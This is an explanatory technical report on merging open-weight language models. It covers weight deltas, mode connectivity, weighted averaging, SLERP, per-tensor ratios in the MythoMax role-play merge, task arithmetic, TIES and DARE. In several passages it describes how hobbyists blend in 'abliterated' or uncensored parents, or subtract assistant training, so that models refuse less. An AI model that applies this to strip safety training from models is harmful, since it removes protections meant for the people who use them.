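# Blending personalities by merging open-weight language models

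## What a merge is and why related checkpoints can be combined

Model merging is the practice of combining the weights of two or more trained neural networks into one, usually without further training. Hobbyists apply it to open-weight language models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and many use it to shape how a model writes. They blend a model that produces vivid fiction with one that follows instructions well, perhaps add one that seldom refuses a request, and keep the blend whose prose they like best. Song and Zheng (2026) point out in their survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, that an averaged blend needs no more computing resources to run than one of its source models.

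Other methods can produce a similar character. Training one model on a mixture of fiction, dialogue and instructions requires the data and a lot of computing power, whereas merging requires only the finished models. Prompting describes the character in the text that the model reads and leaves the weights unchanged. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models at every use, so all of them have to keep running.

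### Checkpoints, parents and deltas

A language model predicts the next piece of a text using its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a saved set of all those weights. Developers first train a network on an enormous body of text, which produces a pretrained checkpoint. Anyone who has that checkpoint can fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller, narrower collection of text. Fine-tuning produces a new checkpoint in which every number has a counterpart in the old one, though many of the values have changed. The models whose weights go into a merge are its parents, and their common ancestor is their base model.

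Role-play blends draw on three kinds of parent model. A role-play fine-tune has had extra training on fiction or character dialogue, and makers want its description, distinct voices and tendency to stay in character. An instruct model has been trained to follow instructions as an assistant, and usually to refuse some of them. It should help the blend follow the user's directions and keep track of a scene. An uncensored model has been trained or edited to refuse less. Some are labeled "abliterated", meaning the editor removed an internal direction linked to refusal. Makers probably add an uncensored parent so that the blend won't break off a violent or sexual scene with an apology, though this motive is hard to document.

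The hobbyist Gryphe hoped to combine the strengths of two parent models in a 2023 role-play merge, MythoMax L2 13b. On the model's Hugging Face page, Gryphe credits MythoLogic-L2 with "robust understanding" and Huginn with "extensive writing capability". The recipe assumed that different blocks of weights inside a layer do different jobs, so one parent could handle the input and the other the output. Gryphe writes that this "seems to have" worked, based on impression rather than measurement.

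The kinds also overlap. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) used twelve public fine-tunes for each base model it tested. The twelve for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct include an abliterated version, one with "Unhinged" in its name, and models for finance and Italian. An abliterated copy of an instruct model keeps nearly all of its assistant training, so adding it to a blend adds much more than a lower refusal rate.

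To see what a fine-tune has changed, subtract its base model from it:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_base

Here θ stands for the whole list of weights, and the subtraction goes weight by weight. The result τ is the delta, which papers also call a task vector. Take an imaginary model with only three weights, and two fine-tunes of it:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.50 | −0.20 | 1.00 |
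| Role-play fine-tune | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Delta of the role-play fine-tune | +0.20 | 0 | −0.10 |
| Uncensored fine-tune | 0.50 | −0.50 | 1.10 |
| Delta of the uncensored fine-tune | 0 | −0.30 | +0.10 |
| Average of the two fine-tunes | 0.60 | −0.35 | 1.00 |

The average equals the base model plus half of each delta. Weight 1 keeps half of its change from role-play training, and weight 2 keeps half of the shift toward fewer refusals. In weight 3, the two parents' deltas are equal and opposite, so they cancel and the average equals the base value. Plain averaging therefore dilutes whatever only one parent learned. Most merging formulas are designed to control this dilution and cancellation.

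A delta depends on which ancestor is subtracted. Suppose a role-play model was fine-tuned from an instruct model, which was fine-tuned from a pretrained model. Subtracting the instruct model leaves only the changes from role-play training, while subtracting the pretrained model also leaves the changes from assistant training. Either ancestor can serve as the base model. For example, the model card of one 12-billion-weight merge on Hugging Face lists an instruct model, Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407, as its base.

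### Why the midpoint between relatives still works

Nobody trained the model in the last row of the table. A neural network is a long chain of non-linear steps, and a point halfway between two good settings of its weights could easily be useless. The usual test is the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts a set of examples. For two models θ₁ and θ₂, one computes the loss at every point on the straight line between them:

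θ(α) = (1 − α)θ₁ + αθ₂, with α running from 0 to 1

The loss barrier is the highest loss anywhere on that line minus the loss of the worse of the two models. If the barrier is near zero, the models have linear mode connectivity, and researchers say they lie in the same loss basin. A blend from inside the basin predicts text about as well as its parents. But the loss doesn't show which parent the blend writes like, since two models can predict equally well on average and still write quite differently.

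The experiments behind this idea studied how networks train. Garipov and colleagues (2018) found that curved paths of low loss connect independently trained networks, even where the straight line between them crosses a region of high loss. According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), Frankle and colleagues (2020) found that models that branch off from a common checkpoint early in training can be joined by a straight line of low loss. Fine-tunes of one language model share all of pretraining, which is far more than an early stage. *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024) credits Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) and Neyshabur and colleagues (2021) with observing that a straight line of low loss can join such models too.

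Song and Zheng give a bound that helps explain why ancestry matters. If S is a limit on how sharply the slope of the loss can change from place to place, then

loss(average) − ½[loss(θ₁) + loss(θ₂)] ≤ (S/8) · ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖²

The last term is the squared distance between the parents. When both parents were fine-tuned from the same base model, the base weights cancel and only the difference between the parents' deltas remains. In the toy example, the squared distance is 0.20² + 0.30² + 0.20² = 0.17, however large the weights themselves are. Fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little, so the distance stays small and the average cannot be much worse than its parents. Because the bound is only an upper limit, two distant models may still average well, but the formula doesn't guarantee it.

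Unrelated models also have their neurons in different orders, which is a second problem for merging. For example, suppose a tiny network has two inputs, A and B, and two hidden neurons. The first neuron passes on A when it is positive, the second does the same for B, and the output is the first neuron minus the second. Swapping the two neurons along with their connections changes the list of weights but not what the network computes. If the two lists are averaged, both neurons respond to the same mixture of A and B. Each neuron's output connection is +1 in one network and −1 in the other, so these average to zero and the merged network always outputs zero.

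A network with n neurons in each of k hidden layers has (n!)^k such reorderings, and training from a random start settles on an arbitrary one, so independently trained networks generally don't match. Fine-tuned versions of the same model avoid this mismatch because they start from weights in which, as Song and Zheng put it, each hidden unit already has a role, and the unit tends to keep that role. Entezari and colleagues (2021) and Ainsworth and colleagues (2022) worked on repairing the mismatch after training by permuting the neurons of independently trained networks until they line up, after which the loss barrier on the straight line between their weights can nearly vanish. Goddard and colleagues judged that such methods were not yet as widely adopted or as successful as merging models with a common start.

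Their paper also gives a practical example of averaging related models. They merged Llama 2 7B Chat, an instruct model, with Meditron 7B, which had continued training on medical text. Both came from the same base. The linear average scored higher than both parents on all six benchmarks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, it reached 48.44 percent, against 46.37 for the chat model and 33.06 for Meditron. This shows that the midpoint between the two was a working model, but it is only one pair, tested by the people who built the merging tool, and none of the benchmarks measures style.

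A common ancestor still does not guarantee a good blend. *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2022) reports that fine-tuning with a large learning rate, meaning big steps at each update, produced a barrier between the fine-tuned model and its own pretrained model. The fine-tuned model had also come to rely on different features of its input. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) found that, on three tasks, fine-tuned text classifiers could land in separate basins just because they saw the data in a different order or started with different random values in the final classifying layer. Models tended to be connected to those that behaved like them on diagnostic examples and separated from those that generalized differently.

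That result is inconvenient for anyone who chooses models to merge because they behave differently. It is unclear how far it applies to role-play models. Each of those classifiers had a newly initialized final layer, whereas a role-play fine-tune normally keeps its base model's output layer, which removes one source of divergence. The learning-rate result probably applies more directly, since a heavily trained role-play model's weights may be far from those of its base.

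In practice, people who merge models treat a shared ancestor as a requirement. *Model Merging* (2026) experimented on 27 models from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. It chose only descendants of Mistral 7B, on the grounds that merging arbitrary models "is not feasible". Hobbyists make an exception for the layer stack, which places whole layers on top of one another without averaging anything.

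### From model soups to mergekit

Weight averaging is older than today's language models. Goddard and colleagues trace it to a 1996 paper by Utans. In 2018, Izmailov and colleagues averaged checkpoints from a single training run, which gave models that did better on new data. The step toward merging separate models came in 2022, when Wortsman and colleagues averaged several fine-tunes of one pretrained model and called the result a model soup. The same year, Ilharco and colleagues introduced task arithmetic, which adds and subtracts deltas to change what a model can do.

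Hobbyists began merging models for fiction in 2023. MythoMax appeared on 10 August of that year, according to the hosting company Featherless' listing, *MythoMax L2 13b* (2023). Its creator, Gryphe, had already merged the same two models to make MythoMix. For the new version, Gryphe mixed more of Huginn into the weights at the front and end of the model, and reported better coherence.

Mergekit, the software that made such recipes routine, came eleven days later. Ecosyste.ms' *awesome-llama*, an index of open-source projects, dates its repository to 21 August 2023. Charles Goddard, a former NASA and Apple engineer, created it. Arcee, the company that later hired him, says he had been experimenting with merging and found that most of the research papers came without code. Mergekit also drew on hobbyists' ideas. Its GitHub description credits a script by Gryphe with inspiring one feature, which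 lets the merge weight change gradually across the model.

A mergekit user writes a short text file that names the parents, the method and the merge weights, and the program carries out the merge. It loads only the model weights it needs at a given moment, so a merge can run on a laptop without a graphics card. Others can copy and alter the file. In their paper, Goddard and colleagues mention thousands of merged models. Some hobbyists were making models purely as ingredients for other models. For example, the Hugging Face account *MergeFuel* holds checkpoints that its owner, Undi, advises people to merge or train further before use.

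Arcee once moved mergekit to a licence that restricted some commercial uses, but returned it to the LGPL, a standard open-source licence, on 31 October 2025. Atkins (2025), in *Mergekit Returns To Its Roots*, cites developers' complaints about friction as one reason for the return.

### How common merges are

Merges made up about 2.2 percent of the derived models on Hugging Face in the best recent count, by Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They collected the records of all 2.56 million models on the site on 3 February 2026 and found 14,455 merges, 243,502 fine-tunes, 270,177 adapters (small trained add-ons to an unchanged model) and 124,908 quantized models (copies with less precise weights). Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) studied 1.86 million models in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* and also call merges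 "considerably more rare" than other derivatives.

The true number could be higher, because the count depends on what uploaders declare. Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues (2025), in *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models*, found that fewer than 30 percent of models on the site specify a parent. The count also includes some models that are not weight merges. Wei and colleagues illustrate a merge with Nvidia's Eagle2.5-8B, but its declared parents include an image encoder and a language model, whose weights can't be averaged together.

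The 2.2 percent figure understates how much merges matter for some kinds of models. In the data of Horwitz and colleagues, merges were about 35 times more common among language models than among vision models. Merged language models also had 30 percent more influence than their unmerged siblings, measured by their descendants' downloads, though the researchers warn against treating this as causal. *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?* (2025) assembled one set of 143 models to study how ancestry predicts performance. Of these, 81 were merges, but the set was selected for research and is weak evidence about the site as a whole. Wei and colleagues classify models by how they were derived, not by purpose, so the share of role-play blends among the 14,455 is unknown.

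## Weighted averages and SLERP

The simplest merge is a weighted average. Given two parents, A and B, and a merge weight w between 0 and 1, every number in the blend is

θ = wθ_A + (1 − w)θ_B

With w = 0.7, a weight that is 0.70 in parent A and 0.50 in parent B becomes 0.64. If A and B share a base model, each of them equals the base plus its own delta, and the formula becomes

θ = w(θ_base + τ_A) + (1 − w)(θ_base + τ_B) = θ_base + wτ_A + (1 − w)τ_B

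In a weighted average of two parents, the two shares of the base add up to one, so the base is unchanged and only the deltas shrink. Averaging full weights therefore gives the same result as averaging the deltas and adding them to the base, as *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Transfer via Model Merging* (2024) also notes. An even blend of two parents halves each delta, as in the three-weight example, and an even blend of five reduces each to a fifth.

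### How much an average dilutes its parents

The length of a delta, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared entries, measures how far fine-tuning moved a model from its base. If two deltas have the same length L, the distance of their even blend from the base depends only on the angle between them. Let c be the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for deltas that point the same way, 0 for deltas at right angles (orthogonal deltas) and −1 for opposite ones. Then

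distance of the blend from the base = L · √((1 + c)/2)

When two parents' deltas (their weight differences from the base model) both have length L, their equal-weight average has length L if the deltas are identical and zero if they are opposite. If the deltas are orthogonal, the blend is about 0.71L from the base. With n orthogonal deltas the distance is L/√n, so a blend of four parents is half as far from the base as each parent.

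Real deltas can be nearly orthogonal. Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, fine-tuned Google's small instruct model Gemma-3-1B-IT twice, once to grade how harmful a medical prompt is and once to refuse adversarial prompts. The cosine between the two deltas was 0.011, but the refusal delta was four to five times as long as the other in every layer.

Equal merge weights do not give an equal blend when one delta is much longer than the other. If one is 4.5 times as long and the two are orthogonal, their even average points about 13 degrees away from the long one and 77 degrees away from the short one. The amount of training data may be one reason deltas differ in length. In *Improving General Text Embedding Model*, Li, Nie and colleagues (2024) trained BERT models, which turn texts into vectors for search, on different amounts of data and found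 that delta length rose roughly linearly with the amount. If role-play fine-tunes behave the same way, a heavily trained parent could dominate a 50:50 blend with a lightly trained one without the recipe showing it.

Adding half of a delta also may not produce half of its effect. Xia (2026), in *Data-Free Layer-Adaptive Merging via Fisher Information for Long-to-Short Reasoning LLMs*, merged a model trained to reason at length with its base model to try to shorten its answers without losing accuracy. Common methods assume that outputs change in proportion to the merge weight, but Xia found systematic violations of that assumption. The 0.71 therefore describes only distance in weight space, and one has to test how much of a parent's tone remains at that distance.

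### Moving along an arc

SLERP, or spherical linear interpolation, follows an arc between the parents instead of a straight line. It works on one tensor at a time, treating the tensor's entries as one long vector. A tensor is an array of weights, such as a matrix in a single layer. *Querit-Reranker* (2026) gives the calculation in three steps for merging checkpoints of a search-ranking model.

1. Find the angle Ω between the two parents' vectors: cos Ω = (θ_A · θ_B) / (‖θ_A‖ ‖θ_B‖).
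2. Choose t between 0 (all A) and 1 (all B), and compute two multipliers: a = sin((1 − t)Ω) / sin Ω and b = sin(tΩ) / sin Ω.
3. Add the scaled vectors: θ = aθ_A + bθ_B.

For two vectors of length 1 at right angles, SLERP at t = 0.5 multiplies each by sin 45° / sin 90° = 0.71, and the result also has length 1. A straight average multiplies each by 0.5, which gives a result of length 0.71. When the parent vectors differ in length, the length of the SLERP result changes gradually from one to the other as t increases.

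The formula takes only two models. To combine more, *Querit-Reranker* merges the first two checkpoints, then merges the result with the third, and so on. At each step, it sets t to the new checkpoint's share of the total merge weight so far.

Merge makers usually justify SLERP by saying that it preserves length. *DeLERP* (2025), a community article on Hugging Face, describes a "norm dip" in straight averaging, a loss of length between the parents that might weaken the model. *SimMerge* (2026), which compares merging methods, also gives preserving length as SLERP's purpose. In their mergekit paper, Goddard and colleagues went further and took SLERP's success as a sign that an arc often has a lower loss barrier than the straight line.

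The length lost in a straight average depends on the angle between the parents. The table shows the midpoint for two parents of length 1.

| Angle between the parents | Cosine | Length of the straight average | Multiplier SLERP gives each parent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0 | 0.707 | 0.707 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.577 |
| 10° | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.502 |
| 1.81° | 0.9995 | 0.99988 | 0.50006 |
| 0.92° | 0.99987 | 0.99997 | 0.50002 |

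At small angles, SLERP and the straight average give almost the same result. Dividing by sin Ω can also become numerically unstable as Ω approaches zero, so mergekit switches from SLERP to the straight average when the cosine exceeds 0.9995. *merge llm*, the documentation for another merging program, lists the same default and gives numerical stability as the reason.

### SLERP in practice is usually an average

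Fine-tunes of one base model tend to fall in the bottom rows of the table. In the Gemma experiment, Choudhary and colleagues found a cosine above 0.99987 between the fine-tuned weights and the base in every layer. They conclude that SLERP reduced to the linear merge. At a cosine of 0.99987, a straight average shortens the weight vector by about 0.003 percent. Bfloat16, a common format for storing weights, rounds each weight by up to 0.4 percent, so restoring the lost length would leave most weights unchanged.

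The finding is consistent with the near-zero cosine between the same models' deltas, because the deltas start at the base, while plain SLERP measures angles from zero, and the base weights are far longer than the changes to them. A cosine of 0.99987 corresponds to a delta about 1.6 percent as long as the base weights, if the delta is at right angles to them. Similarly, two people who each walk 1.6 metres from a flagpole in different directions are still in almost the same direction from an observer 100 metres away.

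The argument has a gap because mergekit compares the parents with each other, while the reported cosine compares them with the base. Two models that are each 0.92 degrees from the base could be 1.85 degrees apart, just past the cut-off of 1.81 degrees, but only if their deltas pointed in opposite directions. If the deltas were orthogonal, the parents would be at most about 1.3 degrees apart, well within the range where mergekit averages. The reported cosine between the deltas covers the whole model, so a single layer could still exceed the cut-off, though the correction there would also be tiny.

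Consistent with the geometry, the linear and SLERP merges differed by at most half a percentage point on the three behaviours that Choudhary and colleagues measured. In a rerun with fewer refusal examples, their scores were the same to one decimal place. The merges differed more when the researchers searched for the attention heads, units that move information between positions in the text, that each merge needed for its task. Of 30 heads that only the harm-grading parent had needed, 20 remained necessary in the SLERP merge and 13 in the linear one. The search is partly random and the researchers report one solution per model, so this gap probably comes from the search rather than the weights.

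Weighted averaging and SLERP also performed similarly in an older comparison, where the parent models had probably drifted further apart. Goddard and colleagues merged their chat model and medical model by both methods. SLERP scored higher on four of the six benchmarks, by 0.01 to 0.26 points, tied on one, and scored 0.47 points lower on MMLU. These differences are too small to support a claim that barriers are lower along SLERP's arc.

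Even at wide angles, SLERP produces no direction that a weighted average can't. *Spherical Interpolation for Backward-Compatible Multimodal Representations* (2026) proves this for the vectors that represent pictures and texts in a search system. As the mixing proportion changes, the weighted average of two such vectors, rescaled to length 1, traces the same arc as SLERP, but at an uneven speed. The two methods gave nearly identical results on two image-search benchmarks. The proof uses only geometry, so it also applies to model weights. For two parents of equal length, SLERP at the midpoint is their average multiplied by a constant.

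It is also unclear why distance from zero should matter. *DeLERP* raises this objection to SLERP and proposes taking the direction from the straight average and the length from the longer parent. Its one test merged Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 with its pretrained model at 99.9 percent instruct, so the direction barely changed. On the UGI Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, the writing score rose from 33.07 to 37.03, while the score for willingness to answer fell from 5.5 to 4.5 out of 10. The article attributes the higher writing score to the restored length, but a single merge without a straight average as a control cannot establish that. *Collective Model Intelligence Requires Compatible Specialization* (2024) links the danger of lost length to weight vectors that point in nearly opposite directions, which is far from the case for sibling fine-tunes.

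SLERP makes a difference when it is applied to the deltas, because the angle between them can be close to 90 degrees, as in the top row of the table. Two orthogonal deltas of equal length each get a multiplier of 0.71 instead of 0.5, and the blend ends up as far from the base as its parents. Li and colleagues merged BERT deltas both ways and found that the SLERP result was consistently longer than the average. At the midpoint between deltas of equal length, SLERP is the same as averaging them and then scaling up the result, by a factor of 1.41 if they are orthogonal.

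In Arcee's *mergekit*, plain SLERP uses full weights, while NuSLERP can subtract a base model first and Multi-SLERP accepts more than two parents. *NEXS Multi-SLERP Merges*, a Hugging Face collection with one merge for each of four model families, spherically averages the parents' differences from the base model and adds the result back to the base. The word "SLERP" on a model card can therefore mean an ordinary average or a merge that keeps noticeably more of both parents' traits.

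### Different merge weights for different parts

So far one merge weight has applied to the whole network. Nothing in the formula requires this, and many makers of role-play blends gave each tensor its own ratio:

θ⁽ⁱ⁾ = w_i θ_A⁽ⁱ⁾ + (1 − w_i) θ_B⁽ⁱ⁾, where i numbers the tensors

People who merge models rarely write out hundreds of ratios by hand. Gryphe's 2023 script builds them from a short list, which hobbyists call a gradient (unrelated to the gradients used in training). The worked example in the script's documentation, *BlockMerge Gradient*, uses the list 1.0, 0.5, 0.0 for a model with 24 tensors. The second parent's share falls from 100 percent in the first tensor to about 75 percent by the sixth, 50 percent by the twelfth and zero at the end. The documentation also warns against mixing Llama 1 with Llama 2 models. The merge runs without an error but produces "a garbled mess", as one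 would expect from models with different pretraining.

Several blends from the summer of 2023 used such a list to place one parent near the input and another near the output. The maker of *Chronohermes-Grad-L2-13b* combined Nous-Hermes, for following instructions, with Chronos, for creativity and longer replies. Nous-Hermes has a merge weight of 0.9 in the first layer, which falls to zero by the 25th of 40. In the smaller *MythoLogic-Mini-7b*, Gryphe reduced a Hermes model's weight to zero by the 12th layer and left what the model card calls "the more intricate linguistic aspects" to the other parents. Gryphe mentions benchmarking several gradients before choosing that one, but the card gives no scores.

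Mergekit adopted the gradient idea and can also filter tensors by name, giving attention tensors one value and the rest of a layer another.

### MythoMax and its 363 ratios

MythoMax-L2-13B took the idea furthest. On its Hugging Face page, Gryphe reports a separate ratio for each of 363 tensors. The number fits the architecture of Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers of nine tensors each: four attention matrices, three feed-forward matrices (which transform each position separately) and two normalization vectors. The remaining three tensors are the table that turns pieces of text into vectors, a final normalization vector, and the matrix that turns the result into predictions.

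In *MythoMix-L2-13b*, Gryphe gives 360 ratios for MythoMix, the earlier blend of the same two parents. The three additional ratios in MythoMax are probably for the "single tensors" at the front and end where Gryphe increased Huginn's share.

Both parents were merges themselves. Gryphe's *MythoLogic-L2* describes the first as a gradient merge of Hermes, Chronos and Airoboros, with the three divided almost evenly over the layers. Featherless' *MythoLogic L2 13b* (2023) dates its release to 3 August 2023, a week before MythoMax. Gryphe intended it to understand instructions and complex character cards, which are the character descriptions that role-play users give the model. The second parent, Huginn, combines versions of Hermes, Beluga, Airoboros and Chronos with LimaRP, an adapter trained on role-play. Its maker, The-Face-Of-Goonery, recommends it in *Huginn-13b-FP16* for prose and creativity,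 as well as for knowledge, logic and following instructions.

The parents' skills are less neatly divided than Gryphe's theory requires. In that theory, MythoLogic-L2 provides understanding at the input and Huginn provides writing at the output. But three of their ingredients come from the same families, and Huginn's maker claims it has both skills. Shared ingredients probably also make the two deltas point partly in the same direction, which would reduce dilution in the blend and make it less important which parent goes where.

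The theory also combines two separate hypotheses, because "input" could mean the model's early layers or the tensors that read information into each layer. The idea that tensors within a layer have specific functions suggests different ratios for different types of tensor, but the ratios also included gradients, which change from layer to layer.

Gryphe's only evidence on the MythoMax page is an impression of the result, and Gryphe makes the same claim, word for word, about a different set of ratios on the MythoMix card. That card also lists scores from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a former Hugging Face ranking. MythoMix beat Huginn, one of its parents, on five of the six tests that both models' cards report, including school mathematics (9.93 against 4.32). It scored lower on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (52.08 against 54.46). None of the tests measures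 prose. Beating one parent would not confirm the theory, because a uniform average can also beat its parents, as the medical merge did.

Recent research gives some support to varying the ratios, though not to this particular arrangement. Xia derives a bound on merging error and uses it to justify different merge weights for different layers of a language model. *LARV* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026), a study of image models, describes early layers as sensitive to interference and later layers as holding stable features for particular tasks. Neither result implies that understanding sits near the input and style near the output.

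A direct test would compare three versions of MythoMax built from the same two files. One would keep Gryphe's ratios. Another would use a single ratio that keeps each parent's overall share the same. A third would shuffle the ratios among tensors of the same type, which also preserves the shares but destroys the arrangement by depth. Readers who didn't know which version they were reading could compare the prose, and a separate test could count how often each version breaks the instructions on a character card. If the depth version of Gryphe's theory is right, the original should win on both. If the three do about equally well, only the proportions of the parents mattered. A test of the other version of the theory would keep the arrangement by depth and swap ratios between tensor types within each layer.

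Later recreations cannot replace this comparison because each changed both the parent models and the merge method, so a difference in the writing could come from either. Featherless' *Undi95/ReMM-SLERP-L2-13B* (2023) describes a September 2023 rebuild of MythoMax that switched to SLERP and updated the parent models. Featherless' *MaximalSlerp* describes a gradient SLERP merge of MythoLogic-L2 with a newer Huginn. Gryphe published the script and ratio templates for MythoMax, so anyone with the two original parents could still run the test.

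## Adding deltas from several parents: task arithmetic, TIES and DARE

In a weighted average, each parent gets a share of a fixed total, so every parent added makes the others weaker. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, removed that limit. They multiply each delta by its own merge weight and add the results to the base model:

θ = θ_base + Σλ_iτ_i, where i numbers the parents

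If the merge weights are positive and add up to one, the formula gives the weighted average. But they don't have to add up to one, and they can be negative. *When is Task Vector Provably Effective for Model Editing?* (2025), a theoretical study, allows each λ to be any real number.

In the three-weight example, the plain average of the role-play and uncensored fine-tunes was (0.60, −0.35, 1.00). Adding both deltas with each λ equal to one gives (0.70, −0.50, 1.00). Weights 1 and 2 now have the whole change from the parent that learned it, because task arithmetic prevents dilution. It does not prevent interference, so the changes of −0.10 and +0.10 in weight 3 still cancel.

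Adding full deltas also moves the blend further from the base. If n deltas are orthogonal and each has length L, their sum has length L√n, so a blend of four such parents is twice as far from the base as any one of them. A point that far out may not be in the same loss basin. Ilharco and colleagues therefore chose λ by testing on held-out data. *TIES-Merging* (Yadav, Tam and colleagues, 2023) cites a recommended value of 0.4 for cases without such data. With that value, the four-parent blend would be 0.8L from the base.

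A negative merge weight moves the model away from what a parent learned. Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-2 Large on highly toxic internet comments, then subtracted the resulting delta from the original model. A classifier flagged 0.8 percent of the new model's thousand outputs as toxic, compared with 4.8 percent for the original. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Adding a random vector of the same size changed neither number, so the delta's direction mattered as well as its size. Fine-tuning the original model on non-toxic comments reduced the toxic share only to 1.8 percent.

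Hobbyist recipes can subtract the effect of training even when every merge weight is positive. The community merge *MN Hecate Chthonia 12B* uses Mistral-Nemo-Instruct-2407 as its base and includes the pretrained Mistral-Nemo-Base-2407 among its parents. That parent's delta is the pretrained model minus the instruct model, which reverses the change made by assistant training. Adding it with any positive merge weight therefore removes some of that training.

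### TIES: the larger change wins

Yadav and colleagues designed TIES, short for "trim, elect sign and merge", to reduce interference. It has three steps:

1. Trim each delta. Keep the entries with the largest absolute values, by default the top 20 percent, and set the others to zero.
2. Elect a sign for each weight. Add up the remaining entries from all parents and take the sign of the sum.
3. Average only the entries that have the elected sign, ignoring zeros.

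The result is multiplied by a scaling factor λ and added to the base. The table shows each step for two deltas with four entries each, where the two largest entries of each delta are kept.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ₁ | 0.8 | −0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| τ₂ | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| τ₁ after trimming | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| τ₂ after trimming | −0.5 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
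| Elected sign | + | + | + | none |
| TIES | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Plain average | 0.15 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0 |

The parents' changes conflict at weights 1 and 2, and TIES keeps the larger change both times. For weight 2, trimming has already removed the smaller one. For weight 1, both changes survive trimming, but their sum is positive, so TIES keeps 0.8 and discards −0.5, the second parent's largest change. With two parents, TIES always keeps the larger of two conflicting changes, because their sum has the larger one's sign. *SimMerge* uses the same rule for conflicts in its simplified two-parent version of TIES.

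With three or more parents, smaller entries can together outweigh the largest one. If a third parent had −0.4 at weight 1, the sum would be −0.1, and TIES would average −0.5 and −0.4 to get −0.45. A small change in one entry can also flip the sign of the result. Entries of 0.51 and −0.50 merge to 0.51, while 0.49 and −0.50 merge to −0.50. Training one parent slightly longer or shorter could therefore have this effect.

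The sign election in TIES favors long deltas. Trimming keeps the same share of entries from every parent, but the election weighs those entries by size, so a parent whose changes are several times larger determines the sign in most conflicts. The long refusal delta in the Gemma experiment would probably have this effect.

Conflicts may be fairly rare when there are only two parents. If each keeps 20 percent of its entries at random positions, both keep an entry at 4 percent of positions, and their signs differ at about half of those. Real deltas probably overlap more, but leaving zeros out of the average may still matter more than electing a sign. The ablation by Yadav and colleagues, which removed one step at a time, is consistent with this. On T5-base, a small Google language model, the full method scored 74.5. The score fell to 72.6 when zeros were counted in the average and to 73.1 without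 the election.

The TIES paper also tested whether signs matter. Flipping the signs of the largest 20 or 30 percent of a delta's entries made performance collapse, while flipping the rest had little effect. When the merge used signs from a model trained on all eleven tasks together, the merged model's score rose from 66.4 to 72.0, close to the jointly trained model's 73.1. Better signs would clearly help, but these signs came from the joint training that merging is meant to avoid.

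In the TIES paper's main tests, TIES usually beat task arithmetic, and its advantage grew with the number of tasks. With two tasks, neither method lost much performance. The results depended on tuning, though. On T5-base, with fixed settings and no validation data, TIES scored 69.7, below task arithmetic's 73.2.

### DARE: dropping entries at random

DARE, short for "drop and rescale", thins out a delta without regard to the size of its entries. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, set each entry to zero with probability p and divide the others by 1 − p. For an entry δ, the expected value afterwards is

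(1 − p) · δ/(1 − p) + p · 0 = δ

With p = 0.9, an entry of 0.002 has a nine-in-ten chance of becoming zero and a one-in-ten chance of becoming 0.02.

A layer's output is a sum of many weights multiplied by inputs, so the random errors partly cancel. If x_j is the input that meets entry δ_j, the noise that DARE adds to one output has a variance of

p/(1 − p) · Σ δ_j² x_j²

The factor p/(1 − p) is 1 when DARE drops half the entries, 9 when it drops 90 percent and 99 when it drops 99 percent. The expected output is the same at every drop rate, but a single draw gets noisier as the rate rises. Larger deltas also increase the noise relative to the base model's contribution.

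Yu and colleagues could remove 90 percent of the delta with little loss in models fine-tuned for mathematics, code and following instructions, and up to 99 percent in the largest models. Without rescaling, dropping just 30 or 40 percent made the results noticeably worse. DARE worked when most delta entries were within 0.002 of zero. After continued pretraining on a large body of text, entries could reach about 0.03, and DARE no longer worked.

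That limit may explain a result from Goddard and colleagues, whose medical parent model had gone through continued pretraining. Their merge using both DARE and TIES scored lower than TIES alone on all six benchmarks. On MMLU, the combination scored 41.17 percent and TIES alone scored 45.03 percent, while the plain average beat both.

Papers disagree about why DARE works. *Language Models are Super Mario* attributes its success to the preserved expected value. *A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) argues that random dropping is sufficient but not necessary, and that an edit preserves performance if it is random with respect to each entry's effect on the loss, even if it treats positive and negative entries differently.

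High drop rates don't always work best, either. *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic* (2025) merged fine-tunes of Google's Gemma 2 9B and got its best DARE results at a drop rate of 0.3. All of these tests measure ability. This report covers DARE's effects on personality traits where it discusses merge weights and tone.

Parents' deltas are made sparse before merging in the hope that they will collide less often. At p = 0.9, two parents both keep an entry at only 1 percent of positions. But each surviving entry is ten times as large, so adding the deltas gives each merged weight the same expected value as task arithmetic without DARE. The conflict is just as strong on average, though concentrated in fewer positions.

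Many recipes instead use DARE-TIES, which replaces trimming with random dropping but keeps the election and the averaging, as the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) explains. The election then resolves fewer conflicts, because the parents' entries for a given weight rarely all survive. For weight 1 in the table, the entries are 0.8 and −0.5. With a drop rate of p = 0.9, the first parent's entry survives 10 percent of the time, becomes 8 and wins. The second parent's entry survives alone 9 percent of the time and becomes −5. The expected result is 0.8 − 0.45 = 0.35, close to the plain sum of 0.3 and far from the 0.8 of ordinary TIES. At high drop rates, DARE-TIES therefore behaves on average more like task arithmetic than like ordinary TIES.

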